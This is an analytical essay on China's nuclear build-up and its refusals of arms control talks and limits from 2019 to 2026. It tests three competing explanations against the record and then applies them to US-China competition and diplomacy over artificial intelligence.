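Western arms controllers generally believe that the worse relations between two rivals are, the more carefully they should keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes. Washington and Moscow managed this for much of the Cold War. Zhao argues that Chinese leaders now reject the idea because they consider political threats more dangerous than nuclear escalation. Xi has put regime security at the centre of what he calls a "holistic" approach to national security. For a leader with those priorities, nuclear stability is mainly a means to political stability, and granting it separately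 would give away leverage.

The difficulty for the United States is that Chinese officials have not said what political stability would require Washington to do, or how a president could bind his successors. Zhao suspects that they have not worked this out themselves. In 2011 China defined its core interests to include its sovereignty, reunification, its political system, social stability and sustainable development. Chinese officials have suggested that American criticism of China's human rights record and American export controls both violate these interests.

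Zhao also faults Washington. It regards its own option to use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan as stabilising and any similar Chinese option as destabilising, because it thinks its own cause is just and China's is not. Zhao calls this a "differential" policy. Chinese officials conclude from it that the United States wants nuclear superiority and that its talk of stability is insincere. Any weaker power could reasonably make this complaint, whether or not its ruling party felt insecure.

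Zhao's evidence is hard to check. Much of it consists of private conversations with Chinese experts he does not name, second-hand accounts of Xi's closed speeches, and official slogans. He worked in Beijing for years and probably knows the experts as well as any outsider could. But experts who have lost influence have a reason to say that policy no longer makes sense, and officials who still have influence were presumably less willing to talk.

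Zhao's conclusions are more cautious than some summaries suggest. He finds no evidence in Chinese leaders' statements that they seek numerical parity. Xi and his generals have spoken of "asymmetric" counterbalance, which seems to mean that China need not match the American arsenal to make Washington hesitate. Zhao thinks the leadership decides on each stage of growth as it comes. He also considers it too early to say that China has adopted a doctrine of nuclear war-fighting. The Rocket Force now talks of fighting and winning wars, but its officers may simply be showing loyalty by repeating Xi's general orders to prepare for war.

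### Military explanations

In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms in turn. Henrik Stålhane Hiim, M. Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan applied this idea to China in "The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma" (2023), arguing that the conventional and nuclear rivalries intensify each other. As China's conventional forces grow stronger in East Asia, the United States develops weapons to offset them. Some of these, such as missile defences and precise conventional missiles, also threaten China's nuclear forces. Chinese strategists also suspect that Washington will become more willing to use nuclear weapons in a limited way as it loses its conventional lead.

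Zhao's own interviews support part of this. He reports that many Chinese experts worry about American nuclear escalation over Taiwan and point to the low-yield warheads on American submarines. The Chinese military therefore seems to want to be able to answer a small nuclear attack with a small one. Zhao objects that this might explain more accurate regional missiles but cannot explain hundreds of silos for missiles that reach Chicago. A defender of the security-dilemma account would say that the silos serve an older purpose, which is to help China's missiles survive a first strike. They may also be meant for launch-on-warning, which the Pentagon thinks China is preparing for. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the United States and Russia both have silos and warning systems for that purpose, and that both insist such a posture is stabilising.

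An American offer to limit missile defence should slow the build-up if American programmes drive it, but would achieve much less if Xi's political fears do. The two accounts partly overlap, however. Leveringhaus, citing Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, describes counterbalance as a geopolitical rather than a technical judgement, made by leaders who think that more weapons will steady relations in a hostile world.

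Ashley Tellis, an American strategist, challenged Zhao in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, arguing that China's nuclear goals were "thought through carefully" and had a military logic. In *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*, Zhao replied that a closed system that rewards loyalty over technical judgement does not deserve such confidence, and again cited "zero COVID". He also argued that motives matter as well as weapons, because they help to predict how China will respond to American countermeasures. Tellis's view implies that China will stop building when it can carry out a set of military tasks it has in mind, while Zhao's implies that nobody in Beijing knows how many weapons would be enough. Outsiders can hardly tell a secret plan from a confused policy, and faulty silo lids are evidence of bad workmanship rather than bad strategy.

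David Logan and Phillip Saunders of the US National Defense University took a more systematic approach in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development* (2023), comparing several models of what China might want with data on its forces. According to Kakihara's *The Strategic Intent behind China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), the best supported explanations included control of a regional war and a "nuclear shield", meaning the ability to strike American cities so reliably that Washington would hesitate to intervene if China attacked Taiwan. The great strength of the method is that it specifies which weapons to expect under each explanation, but it is limited because silos are useful under nearly all of them.

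### Parity as an invitation

Kakihara, writing for a Harvard programme on US-Japan relations, argues that China's nuclear behaviour depends on relative power and passes through three phases. A weak China keeps a small force and promises not to use it first. As the gap narrows, it builds a larger and more varied force, makes the United States vulnerable, and uses that vulnerability as a shield to act more boldly in its own region. If it ever believes itself superior, it may use nuclear threats actively. This scheme contradicts the hope that Chinese and American ideas of stability will converge. Kakihara bases it on Sun Tzu, who advised caution when weak and contest when equal, and on Mao's theory of protracted war, which moves from defence through stalemate to counter-offensive.

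This is close to what Johnston's reading of the military classics implied. It also implies that China is deliberately creating the stability-instability paradox that Japanese experts raised in 2017. China could then accept mutual vulnerability and become more dangerous to its neighbours as a result.

Kakihara places China in the middle phase already, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites China's growing arsenal, its missiles with several warheads and its new submarines and bombers, all of which would also suit a country that only wanted its retaliatory force to survive. It describes this phase as one in which a state seeks parity, but Zhao found no support for that aim in Chinese leaders' own statements. It also treats the Pentagon's projection of 1,500 warheads by the mid-2030s as current. Kakihara's argument is stronger when it warns that parity in vulnerability, which can arrive long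 before parity in numbers, may make a rival bolder.

Soviet history supports that warning, but not the conclusion that limits are hopeless. Brezhnev accepted limits on Soviet missiles when he signed SALT II in June 1979, then took greater risks elsewhere by sending the army into Afghanistan that December.

### At 1,000 warheads, and at 1,500

With 1,000 warheads China would have a little over a quarter of the present American stockpile, and with 1,500 about two-fifths. When Brezhnev signed SALT I in 1972, the Soviet Union had about as many launchers as the United States but only about half as many warheads of all kinds. The Soviet precedent therefore gives no clear threshold, and anyone who expects China to follow it should say in advance which count matters.

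Those who attribute China's behaviour to weakness should expect it to disclose more about its force once it has 1,000 warheads, because with several hundred launchers it could do so safely, even if it could not yet accept a cap. If China were just as secretive at 1,500 warheads, they would have to argue that the United States had built much larger missile defences in the meantime, as planned under Golden Dome, or that China was waiting until it had as many warheads as the United States.

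If the security dilemma explains the build-up, the warhead totals matter less than what Washington does while China is building. The Chinese arsenal should level off near 1,000 warheads if the United States shows restraint, but grow towards 1,500 and beyond if it adds interceptors and warheads. Those who favour the nuclear-shield explanation would expect the build-up to slow once Beijing was confident it could deter American intervention. They would look for its effects around Taiwan rather than in the warhead count.

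Zhao argues that Chinese leaders expect American hostility to decline once they have shown enough strength. He expects it to grow, because Washington will see a large, unexplained arsenal and assume the worst. Beijing may then decide that it has not built enough and go from 1,000 warheads to 1,500, with no obvious stopping point short of a political settlement. Zhao does not think the outcome is fixed, because leaders who decide one stage at a time can also decide to stop, which gives foreign governments some chance to influence them.

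So far the figures do not support any one of these accounts over the others. Warhead production slowed in 2024, but political reassurance is an unlikely cause, because China broke off nuclear talks that year, relations with Washington were poor, and the United States offered no restraint on missile defence. The purge of the Rocket Force and the repair of faulty silos may be better explanations, but neither is evidence of how many warheads Xi wants.

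### Where the "power politics mindset" comes from

Zhao uses "power politics mindset" for the belief that a country must protect itself with its own material strength because rules, persuasion and institutions will not protect it. He thinks this belief connects the leaders' insecurity to their ambition, because a government that believes only strength protects China will want more of it whether it is frightened or ambitious. His explanation depends heavily on this belief, which could fit any of the three views of why China resists.

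Weakness is the simplest explanation for this mindset. Mao said that the Americans behaved reasonably only when they had no other choice. Wang Jisi of Peking University reports a common Chinese view that Washington will not change its arrogant approach until China is stronger than the United States. People who have dealt with a much stronger power often reach such conclusions, and some of them have been right. If weakness were the only cause, the mindset should soften as China's position improved. But the view Wang reports would require China to overtake the United States, which goes well beyond having a secure second strike.

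The belief may no longer depend on the conditions that produced it. Chinese officials and experts work in a closed information system, where they hear few challenges to the official view of the United States. Zhao found that most of the Chinese security specialists he talked to, including some who work on weapons of mass destruction, seemed to believe that the United States was running illegal biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. They treated American denials as further proof of bad faith. Beliefs this settled resemble Snyder's strategic culture, although they are only decades old and have little to do with Sun Tzu.

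Regime insecurity alone is the least convincing explanation for the build-up. The Communist Party was at least as afraid of losing power around 1990, but it kept the arsenal small. Xi gave his first instructions to the missile force in 2012, before the worst of the quarrel with Washington. Fear for the regime could have led to the silos only because China also had a leader who believed that arms were the remedy, an economy that could pay for them and a system in which nobody could tell him he was wrong.

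Regime insecurity better explains what Xi wants the weapons to protect. A government that fears only a first strike can be satisfied with enough surviving missiles, and an outsider can roughly calculate how many that is. Xi also fears foreign ideas, foreign criticism and a popular uprising that he would blame on foreigners. Even if the United States fully accepted China's second-strike capability, he would still consider its free press a form of attack.

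## China's answer to arms control proposals as its arsenal grew, 2019–2026

While China was building its new missile silos, American officials repeatedly asked it to discuss its nuclear weapons, and Chinese officials had to explain in public why they would not. The foreign ministry publishes transcripts of its press conferences, so outsiders can check the reason it gave for refusing each proposal and whether its reasons changed as the arsenal grew, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

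### The invitation to a three-way treaty

In August 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, which had never bound China. Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, expressed deep regret over the withdrawal in *Briefing by Mr. FU Cong* (2019) and called it another act of unilateralism. Trump already wanted a single agreement covering American, Russian and Chinese weapons, and Beijing had rejected the idea that spring.

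The dispute peaked in the summer of 2020, months before New START was due to expire in February 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*, the American envoy Marshall Billingslea made any extension conditional on progress towards a three-way treaty that included China, covered all warheads and had strong verification. He also confirmed to a senator that the United States would not restrict its missile defence options in any negotiation with Russia. If the same applied to China, Washington was asking Beijing to declare and limit its warheads without offering any concession on missile defence, the American programme that worried China most.

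Fu replied on 8 July that it was unrealistic to expect China to join. The United States and Russia then had about 6,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China had roughly 300. He said China would take part the next day if the Americans came down to its level, but that everyone knew this would not happen. He called the invitation a "ploy" that would give Washington an excuse to abandon New START. The State Department answered by welcoming "China's commitment to engage in arms control negotiations". Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, then compared the Americans to a bright person who plays dumb. In August Robert Wood, the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, told China that if it wanted to claim to be a responsible power, it needed to act like one (Wood 2020, *Remarks by Ambassador Robert Wood*).

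Fu's suspicion had some basis. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the Americans had put nothing on paper about a wider negotiation. Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, thought China had no incentive to join, because a treaty with equal limits would have to let it build far more weapons. Even Trump said at the end of July that China was "a much lesser nuclear power" and that he would deal with Russia first. Joe Biden extended New START without China soon after taking office in 2021.

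Fu had also said, in an offer that attracted less notice, that China was ready to discuss all issues related to strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction among the five nuclear powers that are permanent members of the UN Security Council. These five already met regularly. In July 2021 Fu discussed strategic stability with his American, Russian, British and French counterparts by video, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). The format commits its members to little, and it suits a country with a small arsenal because Britain and France also have small ones and are equally unwilling to have them counted.

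### One sentence and one meeting

Biden and Xi held a video summit in November 2021. The next day Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two leaders had agreed to look into starting discussions on strategic stability. No such discussions followed for two years.

In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states, including Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The joint statement had required no concessions from him and did not restrain him, so Xi's agreement to it is weak evidence of what China would do in a crisis.

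Sullivan proposed talks again in 2023, in a speech to the Arms Control Association. SIPRI describes the American overtures to China and Russia that year as an attempt to keep arms control separate from other disputes. Beijing agreed to a meeting, and Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington on 6 November. SIPRI counts it as the first US–China dialogue on nuclear issues since 2018.

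*China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a wide range of subjects covered in the talks: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five powers, nuclear security, export controls, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, outer space and conventional arms. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the American side had pressed for more openness about China's forces and for steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war between the two countries, but the Chinese list includes neither subject. The Chinese side asked for dialogue based on "mutual respect" and for each country to respect the other's sovereignty, security and development interests.

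The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* reports that the talks produced no specific result and no date for another round, and that American officials thought them worthwhile simply because they had happened. Nine days later, Biden and Xi met in California and told their officials to follow up on the talks. The timing suggests that Beijing may have agreed to the talks partly to help the summit go well. If so, it had less reason to continue them once the summit was over.

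### The suspension of July 2024

By the summer of 2024 American officials were complaining that China had declined a second round of arms control talks and had not replied in substance to their suggestions. When a Chinese reporter asked about this on 17 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that continued US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", and that China had therefore decided to hold off discussion of a new round (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). Without mentioning the size of any country's arsenal, he said talks could resume if Washington respected China's core interests and created the necessary conditions.

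Weakness cannot explain why Beijing agreed to arms control talks in November 2023 but refused to continue them in July 2024. The military balance had barely changed in those eight months, and what change there was favoured China. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, but these were not new and had not prevented the first meeting. It may have been angrier by July because Taiwan had inaugurated Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, as president in May. It may also have been stalling for other reasons and used the arms sales to blame Washington.

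Zhao would expect a leadership that puts political threats first to behave this way, but a government with no special fear for its own survival might do the same. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2024 Russia, which has as many warheads as the United States, rejected an American offer to keep arms control separate from other disputes, citing American support for Ukraine. Governments commonly punish each other by cancelling nuclear talks, whatever the size of their arsenals. The suspension shows that politics decided whether China would talk, but not that party rule was the political concern.

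China does not always insist on settling the political dispute first. At the same press conference, Reuters asked Lin about a new agreement with the Philippines to open a direct line between the two leaders' offices, meant to keep confrontations in the South China Sea from escalating. Lin spoke of enhancing communication between the two countries' diplomats and coast guards, although their sovereignty dispute had not eased. China is much the stronger party in that dispute, and a telephone line does not require it to disclose any secrets. In November 2024, four months after the suspension, Xi also agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

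### Reasons for refusing, 2020–2026

Trump returned to office in 2025 and asked again. In August, TRT World reported, he said that China was far behind but would "catch us in five years", and that he expected it to be willing to discuss denuclearisation. Guo Jiakun, another ministry spokesman, rejected the idea two days later, and his colleagues rejected later versions of it in 2026. The table sorts the reasons Chinese officials gave. The entries for August 2025 and 5 February 2026 come from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2025* (2025) and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026). The late February entry comes from Infobae, an Argentine news site that relied on China's *Global Times*, and the October entry comes from *中国回应无核化* (2026), a report by Singapore's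 Lianhe Zaobao.

| Date | What China refused | Numbers | Policy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Three-way arms control negotiations | American and Russian arsenals far larger | – | The invitation is a ploy |
| July 2024 | A second round of consultations with Washington | – | – | Arms sales to Taiwan; core interests |
| August 2025 | Disarmament negotiations with the US and Russia | Not on the same level as the US | Nuclear policy and security environment "completely different" | – |
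| 5 February 2026 | Disarmament negotiations | Not on the same level as the US or Russia | No first use and a minimum force, mentioned but not given as the reason | – |
| Late February 2026 | A three-way treaty | Not comparable with the US or Russia | – | The "China threat" is a pretext for American deployments in Asia |
| 16 October 2026 | Disarmament negotiations | Not of the same order of magnitude | – | – |

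Chinese officials cited the small size of China's arsenal whenever they refused to negotiate reductions. The one time they refused even to talk, they cited only politics. With a single such case, the difference may be a coincidence, but it makes sense, because having a small arsenal is a good reason to reject a cap but hardly explains refusing to meet.

China's argument about the number of warheads sounds temporary. Lin said in February 2026 that China would not take part "for the time-being", and in October his colleague Mao Ning said that asking it to do so "at this stage" was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. A weaker power would say the same if it meant to join later. The reasons Guo gave in August 2025 would still apply if China had 3,000 warheads. It could still say that its no-first-use policy made it a different kind of nuclear power, and its security environment would still include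 Taiwan and American alliances. Both Guo and Lin said that China keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires, but neither said what that level was, so the claim would be as hard to refute at 1,500 warheads as at 300.

China's argument about numbers may therefore be partly a pretext, but the American arsenal is still far larger than China's. France and Britain made the same argument in the 1980s with nothing obvious to hide.

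China made its own proposal in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the paper acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks and proposed that all five powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics call such a promise unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. China would give up little, since it made the promise in 1964. The United States would give up more, because it keeps the option of first use partly to protect allies in Asia against Chinese conventional forces. Still, a public pledge is a kind of limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and China has accepted more of a limit here than the United States has, though the pledge does not restrict what China builds.

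New START expired on 5 February 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called this "truly regrettable", said that the treaty was vital to global strategic stability, and urged Washington to respond to Moscow's offer to keep observing its central limits. The next day a Russian reporter asked about Trump's wish for a new and better treaty instead, and Lin replied that the United States should resume its "strategic stability dialogue" with Russia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2026*, 2026). Any government would like its rivals' arsenals capped while its own grows, so China's regret does not help to decide between the explanations.

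Lin used "strategic stability" for a treaty that counted American and Russian warheads, which is close to the Western sense. Three months later, talking with Trump about relations between China and the United States, Xi used the phrase to mean cooperation and manageable differences. Chinese officials evidently understand the narrow meaning and use it when discussing other countries' weapons. This counts against the idea that Chinese habits of thought make the narrow meaning hard to grasp, and suggests that the broad meaning describes what Beijing wants from Washington in particular.

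The same week, American officials accused China of secret nuclear tests (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration accuses China of secret nuclear tests*). Relations improved after Trump visited Beijing in May. In September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises, according to Life.ru's *Китай назвал требование США о ядерном разоружении нереалистичным* (2026). Chinese and American officials also met quietly on the sidelines of international gatherings that year to discuss the testing allegations. But on 15 October Trump told an interviewer that he was talking to both Russia and China about denuclearisation, and Mao Ning repeated the standard refusal the next day. Five months of warmer relations had made China more willing to discuss the allegations in private, but not to accept a cap.

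### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi received Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The full text of their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), is very short. In the preamble the three presidents committed themselves to maintaining strategic stability and international security, without defining either. Three of the four numbered points concern reform of the United Nations, production of refined petroleum and the limits of the International Criminal Court's authority. The last point repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and adds that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It sets no limits or timetable, and names no participants or agenda for the dialogue.

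The speeches went a little further than the declaration. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), Xi said that the three should adhere to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and "maintain global strategic stability", so he too can use the phrase in a nuclear context. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a mechanism for communicating in crises, neither of which is in the declaration. Xi also urged the great powers to respect one another's core interests. At a separate meeting that day he warned Trump about Taiwan, and according to Xinhua, Trump told him that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. This was modest reassurance, since American presidents had said it before.

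The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. Mao Ning had stressed America's special responsibility for disarmament only a month earlier, so Xi may have left the condition out as a courtesy as host.

That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own arsenal by 2,000. If the Chinese really said this, they were asking for less than in 2020, when Fu wanted the Americans to come down to the Chinese level. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, almost three times as many as China. But Trump often paraphrases loosely, and a Chinese official may have named the figure expecting him to refuse. Trump did say that it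 was "a hard thing" for him to do.

According to an analysis in the American magazine *Responsible Statecraft*, summarised in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, the promised dialogue is important because China had never agreed to discuss nuclear risks in a three-way format. That is true, but Fu offered to discuss almost the same subject in 2020. The main change is that Britain and France are missing. Without them, China is clearly the smallest nuclear power in the talks, a position that a government worried about its weakness would normally avoid. But the format also gives China equal standing with the two largest nuclear powers. Xi invoked the three countries' role as the main victors of the Second World War, so he may have valued that status more than he minded the comparison.

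The Arms Control Association's account, published in December, gives no date for a first session.

### How the explanations score

The next table places each event on the four-part scale of convergence and lists the explanation whose predictions it fits best. "Issue linkage" means using one dispute as leverage in another, which a government may do even when it does not fear for its survival.

| Event | Place on the scale | Best fit |
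|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a three-way treaty, 2020 | Limits refused; talks among five offered | Power asymmetry |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2021 | Words about future talks | None in particular |
| Five-power statement, 2022 | Endorsing a sentence | None in particular |
| Washington consultation, 2023 | Holding talks, once | Issue linkage |
| Suspension, 2024 | Talks withdrawn | Issue linkage or regime insecurity |
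| White paper, 2025 | A limit on use proposed, none on forces | Power asymmetry or strategic culture |
| Refusals, August 2025 to October 2026 | Limits refused | Power asymmetry |
| Shenzhen declaration, 2026 | Endorsing a sentence and promising talks | Issue linkage or regime insecurity |

None of these exchanges led China to change its forces or doctrine, so the fourth kind of convergence does not appear.

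Beijing's position on talks has followed its political relations with Washington. Those relations changed a great deal between the suspension of talks and the Shenzhen meeting, while the nuclear balance changed little because Chinese warhead production had slowed. Beijing's position on limits has stayed the same whether relations were good or bad. If talks and limits are treated as a single question of "arms control", the record contradicts every explanation.

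China refused a three-way format in 2020, when its arsenal was much smaller, and accepted one in 2026. This long trend fits the power-asymmetry explanation, and a defender could argue that arsenal growth since 2020 has made Beijing confident enough to talk and that the suspension was an interruption. But the format China accepted in 2026 was for a conversation, not the treaty it had refused.

The strategic-culture explanation predicts that China will steadily resist arms control whatever the political conditions. The prediction holds for limits, although weakness explains China's resistance to them more simply. It fails for talks, and the explanation cannot easily account for Lin's use of the narrow vocabulary. No-first-use is the only subject on which Chinese policy has kept a distinctive character since 1964.

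### What would tell them apart

The new dialogue could be more informative than the press conferences, because China will have to say what it wants. If it asks for limits on missile defence, or for Washington to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, those are things a weaker nuclear power needs. If it asks first for statements about Taiwan, export controls or respect for its political system, that would support Zhao's explanation. A skilled delegation may ask for everything, and then the order in which it drops its demands will matter more than which demands it made.

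An agreement between China and the United States to notify each other of missile launches would be a good early test of these explanations. China has such an agreement with Russia and already tells Washington about some launches voluntarily, so the idea is familiar. A binding agreement would hardly weaken its deterrent. If weakness or unfamiliar ideas explain China's position, it should therefore be willing to sign, and a refusal would point to politics.

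The European Council on Foreign Relations also suggests that China set up a nuclear risk reduction centre like those the United States and Russia operate around the clock. Washington used its centre on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the higher American alert was not aimed at Russia. Such a centre is useful only if the officers on duty are allowed to reply. A party that distrusts its own officers might open one but still require top leaders to approve every reply. The *Responsible Statecraft* analysis recommends regular tests of any new emergency channel, which would soon reveal such a requirement.

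A ceiling on launchers would be harder to agree on and would test the Soviet precedent most directly. The same paper cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A voluntary ceiling at that level would therefore require China to give up almost nothing for now and would give it equality on paper. Brezhnev signed SALT I on similar terms, with about as many launchers as the Americans but far fewer strategic warheads. If China rejected such a ceiling, its argument from numbers would look much weaker, unless it could show that it did so because of the extra warheads the United States can put on its launchers. The proposal includes no verification, and the council's analysts think it could become unstable without any.

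The simplest test of the dialogue may be whether it survives a quarrel, and one could come soon. The trade truce between Washington and Beijing expires on 10 January 2027, and the United States will presumably sell more weapons to Taiwan at some point. In 2024 Beijing broke off nuclear talks with Washington over such sales. If its officials keep attending after the next sale, either they have begun to see some value in the talks themselves or Russia's presence has made leaving more awkward.

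## What the three explanations imply for AI

China has never negotiated about nuclear weapons as an equal, so its record cannot show how it would behave as one. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers a rough test, because Chinese companies build models that trail the best American ones by months, and officials from the two countries have discussed the risks of AI, on and off, since 2024. If weakness explains China's resistance to nuclear limits, Beijing should be less resistant to limits on AI, where it is less weak.

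### How close China is

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out hacking tasks and compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

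These figures cover cyber tasks only, and the gap in capability can grow even as the lag shrinks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the abilities of the best models double every eight months and China is eight months behind. The American models are twice as capable. If abilities start to double every four months while the lag shrinks to five and a half, the American models are about 2.6 times as capable, so a few months can matter a good deal. That same July, British and American government testers judged Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

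The American lead is much larger in computing power, meaning the specialised chips that companies need to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that, of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers in its records, the United States had about three-quarters and China about 15 per cent. The ratio is uncertain because the records covered only a small part of the world's machines and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose theirs.

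American export controls are meant to keep this gap open. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He said Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own, and he thought the firms were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he had a reason to make the gap sound wide.

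Chinese firms have also rented American chips in other countries, which may partly explain how they built good models with so few of their own. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. If the rule works, the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again.

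Whether China has reached parity in AI therefore depends on whether one compares the quality of its models or the number of copies it can run. A country with five times as much computing power can run five times as many copies of an equally good model, whether to write software or to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks, and China is well behind in computing power. Its nuclear weapons program was similar. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic test, but stayed far behind in the number of weapons.

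### What each explanation predicts

If weakness drives Chinese policy, Beijing should be fairly willing to discuss models, where it is close to the United States, and wary of any limit on computing power that would make the American lead permanent. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 20. As with warheads, a freeze or an equal percentage cut would keep the ratio where it is. A rule that nobody may spend more than 20 units on training a single model would still let the Americans train five such models at once to China's one. Only a ceiling on total computing power, at or near the Chinese level, would give China equality, and no American government is likely to offer one.

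China would probably ask for an end to export controls before it accepted any limit on computing. Those controls are the American programme that most threatens to keep China behind in AI, as missile defence is in the nuclear relationship. Trump gave Beijing some reason to see them that way in a Fox News interview in November, when he suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

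The strategic-culture explanation predicts that the two countries would think differently about AI even if they were equal in models and chips. Li Bin's idea of technical lagging implies that China would want to master any important AI technology before discussing whether to restrain it. His broad notion of a security challenge implies that Chinese officials would count unemployment or social unrest among the dangers of AI, while American negotiators might list only attacks and accidents.

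If fear for party rule is the main cause, talks are likely to start and stop as political relations improve and worsen, and Beijing is likely to keep certain subjects off the agenda. Chinese rules issued in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreign proposal to inspect the output of Chinese models, or how the police use them, would directly affect party control.

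The table applies the three explanations to subjects that negotiators might raise. The entries are inferences, like those in the earlier table on nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Power asymmetry | Strategic culture | Regime insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on computing power | China refuses, because it would fix the American lead | China refuses until it has mastered the technology | China's answer depends on political relations more than on the terms |
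| Warnings about AI incidents | China agrees, because a warning exposes little | China agrees, but the two sides disagree about what counts as an incident | China uses the channel in good years and ignores it in bad ones |
| Tests before release | China agrees while its models are close to the best | China agrees, but tests for a wider range of harms | China agrees if foreigners stay out of questions of censorship |
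| Human control of weapons | China agrees, because it costs nothing | Hard to predict | China agrees readily, because control stays with the leadership |
| Surveillance | Weakness gives no reason to refuse | Some reluctance | China refuses to discuss it |

### The talks so far

Biden and Xi agreed at their California summit in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The head of the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting as part of managing relations with the United States. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

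In the same months, Beijing was putting off a second round of nuclear consultations. By the end of Biden's term there had been two official meetings, one on AI and one on nuclear issues, and both followed from the effort to improve relations around the California summit. China's relative strength in AI made little difference, which counts against a power-asymmetry argument that China was readier to talk about AI because it was less far behind.

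The most specific agreement of the period concerned both nuclear weapons and AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. That September, about 60 governments at a conference in Seoul had endorsed a document on military AI that also included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not sign. Beijing may have disliked other commitments in the document, but Xi seems to have preferred making the promise to an American president, as the leader of one of two leading powers, to signing a text that others had drafted.

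China's stated grievance, American arms sales to Taiwan, was unresolved when the two leaders met in Lima. China had suspended nuclear consultations over the sales in July, and Washington had approved another sale worth about $2 billion three weeks before the meeting. The sentence about human control could evidently be agreed without the political conditions that consultations required. It involved no disclosure or inspectors, and a party that keeps its warheads away from its own officers has little wish to give software control of them. Xi accepted the sentence in much the same words that American officials had been using, so it does not support the idea that Chinese leaders find Western thinking about nuclear risk unfamiliar.

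The next government talks took place in September 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing had improved relations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led them in New York, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first" dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The officials who negotiated tariffs were now also in charge of AI. This arrangement suits the Chinese preference for treating the relationship as a whole, though Washington also chose to give the job to its Treasury secretary. It also means that a breakdown over trade could disrupt the AI talks.

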